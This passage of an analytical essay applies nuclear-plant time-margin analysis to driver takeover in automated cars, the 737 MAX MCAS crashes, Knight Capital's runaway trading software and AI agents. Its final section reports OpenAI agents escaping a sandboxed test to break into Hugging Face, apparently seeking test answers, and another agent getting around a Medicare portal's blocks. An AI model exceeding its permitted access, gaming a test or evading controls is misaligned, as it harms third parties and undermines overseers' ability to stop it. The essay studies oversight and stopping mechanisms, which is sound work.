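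Giving drivers more time still helps, because they use only part of it. *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (2026) cites evidence that each additional second of warning adds only 0.2 to 0.3 seconds to the takeover. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), a review of 100 articles, lists an experiment by Wu and colleagues (2024) in which the mean takeover time was 2.07 seconds with a 3-second budget and 3.08 seconds with a 15-second budget. On average, drivers had about 12 seconds left with the longer budget and less than 1 second with the shorter one.

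Newer experiments vary the distraction, and some also vary the warning time. In *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling*, drivers in a simulator approached roadworks with 4, 6, 8 or 10 seconds of warning while doing one of four other tasks. *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025) gave drivers a fixed 7 seconds of warning before a crash site, and used three traffic densities and a memory task with three levels of difficulty.

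In the second experiment, the request came 30 to 60 seconds after the automation took over, and participants were told to drop the memory task at once. A driver who has spent an hour watching a film would probably take longer. Prior experience matters too, and most drivers would have had little or no practice before their first real emergency, whereas participants in an experiment often take over several times.

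Records from real cars appear to show faster responses. Liang and colleagues calculate a mean of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers that four manufacturers reported. But those drivers may have been testing the cars and watching the road, so their times are a poor guide to how quickly a distracted owner would respond.

At level 2, there may be no takeover request from which to measure the driver's response time. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) studied everyday driving and found that many drivers intervened without a request. It therefore measured how long before the automation disengaged the driver first acted. A nuclear analysis gives no credit for an action without a cue. A level 2 driver does have a cue, the road itself, but has to be looking at it to notice.

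### How many drivers would be late

The number of drivers who would miss a deadline depends on the spread of takeover times as well as the average. Liang and colleagues list the spread for several experiments. In one of these, by Li and colleagues (2018), drivers were reading when the request came. The mean takeover time was 3.61 seconds for younger drivers, with a standard deviation of 1.79, and 4.33 seconds for older drivers, with a standard deviation of 1.84.

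Takeover times usually have a long tail of slow drivers, so a lognormal distribution is a reasonable choice, as it is for nuclear crews. For the older drivers, the log standard deviation is √ln[1 + (1.84/4.33)²] = 0.41 and the median is 3.98 seconds. The share who would not have responded by each deadline is:

| Drivers | After 5 s | After 7 s | After 10 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger, reading | 18% | 5% | 0.8% |
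| Older, reading | 29% | 8% | 1.2% |

Researchers often use 7 seconds as the time budget for distracted drivers. By then, about one in 12 of the older drivers would not yet have responded (see the 7-second column).

These figures are estimated from only the mean and standard deviation of each group. They may be too high for a real emergency, because the situation in the experiment was not urgent. The 10-second result also depends heavily on the choice of distribution. A normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation would put 0.1% of older drivers past that deadline instead of 1.2%.

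The spread of takeover times can matter more than the average. In an urgent scenario that Körber and colleagues (2016) tested, younger drivers who were talking on the phone in medium traffic took 3.70 seconds on average, slightly longer than the younger readers. But the standard deviation of their times was only 0.97 seconds, so about 0.5% of them would miss a 7-second deadline, compared with 5% of the readers.

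### Touching the wheel and regaining control

Under the international definition, takeover time ends at "the start of manual driving," which researchers interpret in two ways. Some end it when the driver's hands return to the wheel, and others at the first deliberate input, such as pressing the brake pedal more than 10% of the way down. Liang and colleagues prefer the second interpretation, citing evidence that the time to get hands and feet into position varies little between scenarios, possibly because the movement is largely a reflex.

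Even a driver who makes a deliberate input may not have the car under control. In *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling*, pressing the brake immediately switched steering and speed fully to manual control, whether or not the driver was ready to handle both.

A simple calculation shows how much the choice of endpoint matters. Suppose a car traveling at 120 km/h is 7 seconds from a stationary obstacle, or 233 meters away. Stopping at 8 m/s², which is hard braking, takes 69 meters, so the driver must brake within 4.9 seconds. Stopping at a gentler 4 m/s² takes 139 meters, so the driver must brake within 2.8 seconds. If the older readers responded as in the previous experiment, the results would be:

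| Test | Share who fail |
|---|---|
| Respond before reaching the obstacle | 8% |
| Respond early enough to stop by braking hard | 30% |
| Respond early enough to stop by braking gently | 80% |

Some of the late drivers could steer around the obstacle instead, but they would first have to check that the next lane was free. A driver who has just looked up from a book may not know whether it is.

The time margin also depends on whether the time required includes the maneuver after takeover. From the time budgets that researchers suggested, Liang and colleagues calculate an average of 6.00 seconds left after a mean takeover time of 2.65 seconds. If takeover time were the whole time required, the margin would be 226%, more than twice the 100% that the 2004 nuclear panel suggested. However, drivers need part of those 6 seconds to complete the maneuver. In another experiment in the review, 4 seconds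 was the shortest tested interval after takeover that kept collisions below a chosen rate. If those 4 seconds count as execution time, the time required is 6.65 seconds and the margin falls to 30%. In the EPRI/NRC scoping method, a nuclear action with that margin would get no credit. The nuclear threshold was not written for cars, but the comparison shows that the suggested budgets leave less spare time than takeover time alone implies.

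Researchers have not agreed on what counts as a good takeover. Liang and colleagues found 38 indicators, including collisions, sideways acceleration and the driver's workload. These can conflict because a driver who brakes sharply keeps farther from the obstacle but may frighten the passengers or lose trust in the car. Without a success criterion, an analyst cannot say when execution ends, so published takeover times support only a lower limit on the time required.

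A longer time budget is not always better, though, because a driver who sees no hazard when the request arrives may take it for a false alarm. Liang and colleagues propose adapting the budget to the driver and the traffic by predicting the takeover time and adding a buffer. This seems better than one fixed number, but the car would have to predict how slowly a particular driver will respond before it issues the request.

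### What Boeing assumed about pilots

The Boeing 737 MAX had an automatic function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). It moved the stabilizer, an adjustable surface on the tail, to lower the nose when the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) became too high. MCAS worked only in manual flight with the wing flaps retracted, and a high reading from either of two sensors could activate it.

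Pilots could stop or reverse the stabilizer's movement with switches on the control wheel. But if the reading stayed high, MCAS moved the stabilizer again 5 seconds later. To stop MCAS from moving it again, pilots had to disconnect the electric motor with two cutout switches, then adjust the stabilizer by hand.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) helped investigate two fatal crashes involving MCAS. Its *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) examines how Boeing expected pilots to respond if MCAS activated when it should not. Boeing assumed that pilots would easily recognize the resulting movement, take "immediate action" to relieve the force on the controls, and follow a memorized procedure if the movement continued. Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) guidance allowed manufacturers to assume immediate action.

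"Immediate" does not specify a number of seconds, but in nuclear terms it leaves almost no delay and no cognition time. On this basis, Boeing classified the hazard as "major," a less severe category than "hazardous" or "catastrophic," with less demanding safety requirements.

Boeing tested pilots' response in a simulator by moving the stabilizer as MCAS would. Pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the controls get heavier and saw the nose drop. But Boeing did not simulate the false sensor reading that could cause this movement, so the pilots did not face the other alarms that reading would trigger. The Salem nuclear plant had a similar gap in its simulator tests, because it had timed crews only when the valve they were meant to back up was working.

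### What the crews faced

The NTSB describes three flights on which a false reading activated MCAS:

| Flight | Difference between the two sensors | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lion Air, the flight before the crash | About 20° | The crew disconnected the motor and finished the flight |
| Lion Air 610, October 29, 2018 | About 20° | Crashed, killing all 189 people on board |
| Ethiopian Airlines 302, March 10, 2019 | About 59° | Crashed, killing all 157 people on board |

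On each flight, the false reading also set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column, and triggered alerts that the left and right airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The crews therefore had to pick out the stabilizer problem from several symptoms with the same cause.

On Lion Air 610, MCAS first pushed the nose down for 10 seconds. The crew countered it, and MCAS acted again about 5 seconds later. The crew then extended the flaps and left them out for almost 2 minutes. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS acted more than 20 times in 6 minutes. The crew countered each movement, but did not fully counter the last few.

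Each round took only seconds, but the crew kept the aircraft flying for several minutes after the first one. The crew needed to recognize that the motor had to be disconnected, so quicker reactions at the switches would not have solved the problem. Execution time was short and cognition time was long, as with the nuclear crews who did not start feed and bleed in time because two gauges were wrong.

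The Ethiopian crew apparently disconnected the motor soon after the second movement. But the stabilizer was still pushing the nose down, and the pilots had to keep pulling back on the controls. About 32 seconds before impact, the flight data showed brief electric adjustments, which suggests that the motor was connected again. Five seconds after those adjustments, MCAS lowered the nose again. The success criterion therefore had to include bringing the aircraft back into balance as well as using the cutout switches.

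The earlier Lion Air crew's success shows that the action was feasible. But crews succeeded on only one of three flights, so the action resembles the NRC's example of one that is feasible but not reliable. Three flights are too few to estimate a failure rate, and the conditions differed, but they cast doubt on the assumption that trained crews would respond correctly at once.

### What the NTSB found and the FAA changed

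The NTSB concluded that Boeing's assumptions did not adequately account for how multiple alerts affect pilots. It compared the crashes with the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009, when a series of failure messages did not help the crew quickly diagnose blocked airspeed probes. Research on emergencies also suggests that competing alerts can narrow attention and delay responses.

AVweb's *NTSB Addresses Unexpected Pilot Behavior, Multiple Alarms* reports that NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt said neither crew responded as the manufacturer and the regulator had expected. He stressed that the report did not analyze the accident pilots' own actions. The report therefore does not establish how much training or individual decisions contributed.

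On November 7, 2018, soon after the first crash, the FAA had issued an emergency directive that expanded the flight manual's procedure for a runaway stabilizer. The new text described the effects of a false angle-of-attack reading and told pilots to leave the cutout switches off for the rest of the flight. The second crash happened four months later. A clearer procedure could help a crew choose the right action, but it did not remove the alarms or change how MCAS behaved.

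In September 2019, when Boeing was already working on new software and training, the NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. They can be grouped as follows:

- Require Boeing, and the manufacturers of other airliners, to consider every alert that could accompany a failure, and to change designs, procedures or training where needed.
- Tell regulators in other countries about the problem.
- Develop methods for testing assumptions about pilots, and write them into the certification rules.
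- Set standards for systems that show pilots which action matters most, then require airliners to have them.

The third recommendation would bring aircraft certification closer to nuclear practice. A joint FAA and industry study reported in 2002 that no method was available to evaluate the probability of human error for a particular aircraft design. The NTSB thought better methods probably existed by 2019, but the FAA still did not require manufacturers to use them.

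### How the nuclear method carries over

For cars and aircraft, the time margin is still the time available minus the time required, but these inputs are less dependable. An error of one minute barely affects a nuclear action with an hour to spare, whereas an error of two seconds on the road can decide whether there is a collision. The analyst therefore needs the spread of response times as well as the average.

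In cars and aircraft, the cue to act is also more likely than in a nuclear control room to come from the system that is failing. Control rooms must normally have independent displays to guard against this, but a car that does not detect an obstacle will not prompt the driver to take over. On the 737 MAX, one false reading both activated MCAS and set off the alarms that made the activation hard to diagnose.

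Drivers' training differs most from that of nuclear plant crews, because a plant can make its crews demonstrate an action, while a car manufacturer cannot choose its drivers or make them practice. Pilots train for emergencies, but the crews in the 737 MAX accidents faced a combination of alarms that Boeing had not tested.

### Reaching a safe state first

A short takeover time can still work if preventing an accident does not depend on anyone completing the takeover. Under UN Regulation No. 157, a car whose driver does not respond is meant to stop by itself. The system then switches off and the car stays where it is until someone drives it away, so the driver has time to look around first. This is closest to automating the action, one of the remedies described for nuclear plants.

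An automatic stop could make slow driver responses matter much less. Suppose 8% of drivers do not respond in time and the automatic stop fails once in 1,000 attempts (an invented figure). If the two failures are independent, both happen in 8 of every 100,000 takeover requests. Without the automatic stop, 8,000 of those requests would go without a timely response.

However, the failures may not be independent. A fault in the brakes or the power supply could trigger the demand and also make it harder for the car to stop. The United Nations regulation states that the system may no longer meet its requirements after a severe failure. Stopping is also not always safe. The car should stop where the risk is lowest, but if it cannot reach the hard shoulder, it may have to stop in its own lane.

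*New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) reports that in June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems, which can drive without a person as backup. Officials expect the rules to take effect in January 2027, according to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, and manufacturers will have to show that their systems pose "no unreasonable risk." The rules do not cover assisted driving, so takeovers still need to be studied in cars that rely on a driver.

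An aircraft cannot stop in midair, but its automation can be designed not to make a failure worse. On all three 737 MAX flights, the two sensors disagreed by about 20° or more. If the automation had not moved the stabilizer when the sensors disagreed that much, the crews would still have faced several confusing alarms, but they could have dealt with them without also fighting the controls.

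## Stopping trading software and AI agents

Drivers and pilots who have to take over can usually feel or see that something is wrong, but trading software can lose millions of dollars before anyone reads the first alert. An AI agent, a program that uses an AI model to carry out tasks by itself, can do harm that nobody notices for weeks. If the cue comes after the harm, the time available is negative and no response can prevent that harm.

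### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital Americas was a broker that accounted for about 10% of all trading in US-listed shares. On August 1, 2012, the software that split its customers' orders and sent them to exchanges began sending millions of unwanted orders. The fullest account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), in which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, settled its case against the firm. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

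The fault began when a technician copied new code to only seven of eight servers, and nobody checked the work. The eighth server still had a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. A later change had disconnected the counter that stopped this function when a customer's order was complete, so once triggered, the function kept trading.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| From July 27 | The technician misses one server during the update |
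| August 1, about 8:01 a.m. | An internal system starts sending e-mails that name the router and the error |
| 9:30 a.m. | The market opens and the faulty trading begins, after 97 such e-mails |
| Soon after 9:30 a.m. | Senior staff see large positions building up |
| About 10:15 a.m. | Knight stops the orders |

The last time is estimated from the SEC's figure of about 45 minutes. In that period, 212 customer orders produced over 4 million trades in 154 stocks, and Knight eventually lost more than $460 million. The SEC does not record when staff understood the fault or decided to stop the router.

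### Where Knight's time went

The first of Knight's two chances to act that morning was to fix or disconnect the eighth server before the market opened, 89 minutes after the first e-mail. If that had taken 30 minutes (an invented figure), the time margin would have been 197%. But an analyst could not have counted the e-mails as a cue, because Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff generally did not read them when they arrived.

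The second chance was to stop the router after the market opened. Here the deadline depends on how much loss counts as failure. Knight's loss averaged about $10 million per minute of faulty trading, which gives the following rough windows:

| Loss to stay below | Time from the open |
|---|---|
| $1 million | 6 seconds |
| $10 million | 1 minute |
| $50 million | 5 minutes |
| $100 million | 10 minutes |

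The real loss did not build up this evenly, since it also depended on the prices at which Knight later sold the shares. Still, a person could not realistically have kept it below $1 million, but might have limited it to $50 million with a prepared response.

Senior staff quickly saw the positions building up around the open, but had much more difficulty telling where they came from, because the account also held trades from other sources. The monitoring screen did not show the account's limit or raise an alarm, and it lagged when trading was heavy. Knight had no procedure for such an incident, so its technology staff looked for the cause while the router kept trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which spread the fault to those servers.

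Most of the 45 minutes therefore probably went on diagnosis and this failed repair. But staff could have disconnected the router without knowing the cause. The SEC concluded that Knight needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. With a rule to disconnect first and investigate afterward, staff might have needed 2 minutes to notice the problem and 1 minute to act. At the average rate of loss, Knight would have lost about $31 million in that time. But under such a rule, false alarms would sometimes interrupt legitimate trading.

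### Limits that apply before an order leaves

Even 3 minutes is a long time for a router that was making about 1,500 trades a second. The SEC's market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, therefore relies mainly on limits that brokers set in advance. The SEC adopted it in November 2010, so it already applied to Knight. Brokers with access to an exchange must have controls reasonably designed to prevent:

- orders that would take a customer or the firm past a preset credit or capital limit
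- orders outside set limits on price or size, whether singly or over a short period
- orders that appear to be duplicates

The rule does not need to set a response time for staff, because these checks happen before an order reaches the market. People still choose the limits, and the broker must review its controls at least once a year.

Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the positions built up, but had not connected it to anything that could block an order. Knight ended the morning with about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions. If they had all built up in that account at a steady rate, they would have passed the limit in less than a second. One part of Knight's system detected that the customers' orders were complete but did not send this information to the router. A check comparing the orders leaving the router with those entering it could have stopped the trading almost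 at once.

The firm had also had a warning in October 2011, when it lost nearly $7.5 million after a trading desk mistakenly used test data to generate live prices. Knight changed that system to stop quoting prices after a trade, but did not consider whether its other systems needed similar protection. The firm paid $12 million to settle the 2012 case, which the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule.

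Automatic limits can also stop trading when nothing is wrong. If a limit did this 10 times a year and each stop cost $100,000, the false stops would cost $1 million a year. The limit would still be worth having if it prevented a $460 million loss at least once every 460 years. It is harder to justify for a firm whose worst likely loss is small, or whose customers would leave after a few interruptions.

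### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit flaws in software, and had meant to keep them off the internet. The agents were apparently looking for answers to the test. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI gives the following dates:

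| Date | What happened | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | An internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet | The activity continued in June |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raised an alert | On-call staff traced it to a test and advised that the test need not stop |
| July 5 | A second alert followed an outage | Staff took the affected system offline, and testing resumed on July 7 |
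| July 8 | Agents reached the internet again | No response until July 19 |
| July 11–13 | Agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems | No response until July 19 |
| July 19 | A third alert sounded | Staff began to investigate |
| July 20 | Staff linked the agents to the attack | OpenAI began containment |

Counting from July 8, when the agents reached the internet, OpenAI had about 76 hours to stop them before they first obtained internal data from Hugging Face. The alert that led to containment came about eight days after that deadline, so faster work on July 19 and 20 could not have prevented the attack.

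That alert also depended partly on luck. It came from agents' activity inside OpenAI's systems, which played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. Hugging Face announced a security incident on July 16, and OpenAI contacted it the next day, but only to ask, as a customer, whether its own data was affected.

An earlier alert might have given staff enough time, depending on what they had to stop. They reached initial containment within two days of the alert. If the alert had come on July 8 and initial containment had taken 48 hours, the margin would have been 59%. But stopping every task that used this family of models took longer. OpenAI reported that these tasks were shut down by July 23, then found and stopped one more version on July 29. At that pace, a full shutdown would have come too late even with an alert on July 8.

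On June 27, two weeks before the break-in, staff investigated an alert and correctly traced it to a test. They had plenty of time to stop the test but decided not to. On July 5 they found a serious compromise and acted the same day, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not recognize the importance of the agents' messages to one another, and testing resumed two days later. In IDHEAS-ECA, these failures would belong in Pc (mistakes), not Pt (running out of time).

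Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI missed and failed to act on several warning signs. OpenAI accepts in hindsight that some of them could have led to an earlier response. But stopping the one test on June 27 might not have been enough, because the attack came from later tests. OpenAI would also have had to keep similar tests from starting until it understood what the agents were doing.

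### The Medicare portal

The other case took much longer to come to light. On September 24, 2026, Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced that an OpenAI agent had gained unauthorized access to a statistics portal of Medicare, the national health insurance program. *Albanese calls OpenAI agent's Medicare breach 'unacceptable'* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) reports that the agent had been researching public medical spending. OpenAI acknowledged that its models "took actions we did not intend" and said it had found no evidence that they accessed patient records.

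Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* dates the breach to June 18. A later article, Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), uses documents tabled in the Australian parliament and places it at around 4 to 5 a.m. on June 19. The dates agree, because it was still June 18 in Coordinated Universal Time. The later article's timeline gives these intervals:

| Interval | Length |
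|---|---|
| From the breach until OpenAI had recorded it, by August 12 | Up to 54 days |
| From that record until OpenAI e-mailed Services Australia, which runs Medicare, on September 10 | At least 29 days |
| From the e-mail until the agency's security staff saw it | 35.5 hours |
| From then until the agency confirmed the vulnerability on September 15 | About 4 days |

According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal*, OpenAI said it learned of the breach in August, during a wider review of its agents' activity prompted partly by the Hugging Face attack. Without that attack, OpenAI might have taken even longer to find out.

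The interval that mattered most depends on the action. There was about an hour at most to stop the agent, and nobody at OpenAI or Services Australia knew of the breach then, so the later delays could not affect that outcome. But Services Australia also had to fix the portal before someone else exploited the same weakness. Nobody knows how long it had, but 83 of the 88 days between the breach and the confirmation had passed before OpenAI told the agency. Reading the e-mail at once would have saved only a day and a half.

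Albanese said that the portal had blocked some of the agent's requests before the agent found a way around the blocks. Those refusals were a possible cue, and an alarm for repeated refusals might have alerted someone. But a public website probably refuses many harmless requests too, so staff could soon learn to ignore the alarm. The government said it would investigate why its own systems had failed to detect the breach.

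The harm appears to have been small. The portal held aggregate statistics, and Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor." The same delays could have done far more harm at a site that held patients' records.

### Approval, interruption, automatic stops and reversal

Companies can control an agent in several ways, each of which affects a different part of the timeline.

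| Control | Effect on the timeline | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before each action | Nothing happens until a person agrees | Someone has to read every request |
| Monitoring with power to interrupt | Gives a person an earlier cue | The person may still be too slow |
| Automatic stop | Nobody has to act in time | Needs a clear limit and can stop useful work |
| Reversible actions | Postpones the deadline | Some harm cannot be undone |

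Approval before each action is the safest control on time alone, because the software cannot act until the reviewer approves, however long that takes. It becomes impractical when there are many actions. At 5 seconds per trade, one person would need 231 days without a break to approve the 4 million trades Knight's software made in 45 minutes. Approving the 212 customer orders at the same rate would have taken only 18 minutes, but it would not have helped, because the orders were legitimate and the fault came afterward. The approval step has to be close enough to the harmful step for the reviewer to see what the software is about to do.

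The numbers are even larger for AI agents in training. OpenAI's review covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs," according to documents Information Age describes. Spending one second on each of a billion runs would take about 32 years. A company could still require approval for a few kinds of action, such as sending money or deleting records, if reviewers had time to consider each request.

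Monitoring allows the agent to keep working until someone intervenes. Since the July attack, OpenAI has been expanding the automated monitoring of its agents' reasoning and actions. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of finding worrying activity. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour, and if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. If both steps take their full time, the pause begins after about an hour:

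| Case | Approximate time to prevent or limit the harm | Would a pause after one hour help? |
|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital | Seconds to minutes | No, the whole event lasted 45 minutes |
| Medicare portal | An hour at most | Probably not |
| Hugging Face | More than a day from the first alert, by OpenAI's estimate | Yes, if the pause stopped every agent involved |

The last row relies on OpenAI's claim that its current monitoring would have paged staff more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI made this estimate after studying the attack, and the next incident may look different. But the 30-minute rule does address what went wrong on June 27, because staff can now pause an activity when they are uncertain about it, without first proving that it is dangerous. This is like disconnecting a faulty trading router before finding the cause.

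Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to allow effective human oversight. Where appropriate, the people responsible must be able to interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. The article does not specify how much time they must have to do this. Because oversight must be effective, a provider could reasonably be asked to show that a person can notice the problem and press the button before the harm occurs.

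Automatic stops work best when the limit is easy to measure. Trading software can count dollars and shares, and for an agent that should have no internet access, any outside connection crosses the limit. According to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026), OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the company had added monitoring that lets staff stop training if a model goes online in a way it should not. This shortens the delay, but the time required still includes the staff's response. The limit is harder to define for an agent that is supposed to use the internet and visit public websites, like the one that entered the Medicare portal.

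OpenAI is also working on a way to end tests automatically if the people it pages do not respond, much as an automated car stops when its driver does not take over. The stop must not depend on anything the agent can change. OpenAI warns that agents may attack the systems that control them, and recommends several independent safeguards. Similarly, manual controls at nuclear plants must still work when the protection software fails.

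Making actions reversible gives people more time to respond instead of making them respond faster. Suppose an agent can delete files, but the system keeps them for 30 days. If someone checks the deletions once a week, they have at least 23 days to restore a file, which is ample if restoring it takes a day. A 30-day period would have covered the eight days between the Hugging Face break-in and the alert that led to containment, but not the 54 days it may have taken OpenAI to record the Medicare breach.

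A company can restore a deleted file, but once someone has copied its data, it can only limit further damage, for instance by replacing stolen passwords. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the stolen credentials when OpenAI contacted it about them. Knight could sell the shares it had bought by mistake, but only at a loss.

### What people can do in time

People are still needed to set automatic limits, such as how much a router may trade or which systems an agent may enter, and they can do this days or months in advance. Knight's staff had chosen a sensible-looking $2 million limit, but it failed because nobody had connected it to the router.

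People are also better placed to handle problems that develop slowly and have no obvious threshold. On July 20, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among the files their agents had collected, contacted the company and compared evidence from the two investigations. An alarm could have alerted them to unusual activity, but they needed this exchange to establish that the two companies were probably investigating the same incident. People also have time to think about when to restart testing. OpenAI resumed testing two days after the July 5 alert, and nothing in its account suggests that it had to restart so soon.

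Outside reviewers can also help at this slower pace. The Australian inquiry recommended placing independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents, according to Xinhua. They would be unlikely to stop an agent within an hour, but they might question a decision to resume testing or insist on telling an affected government sooner. Kwon said OpenAI would support mandatory reporting of similar incidents in Australia. A reporting deadline could have shortened the at least 29 days that OpenAI took to notify Services Australia, but not the weeks before its security team knew about the incident.
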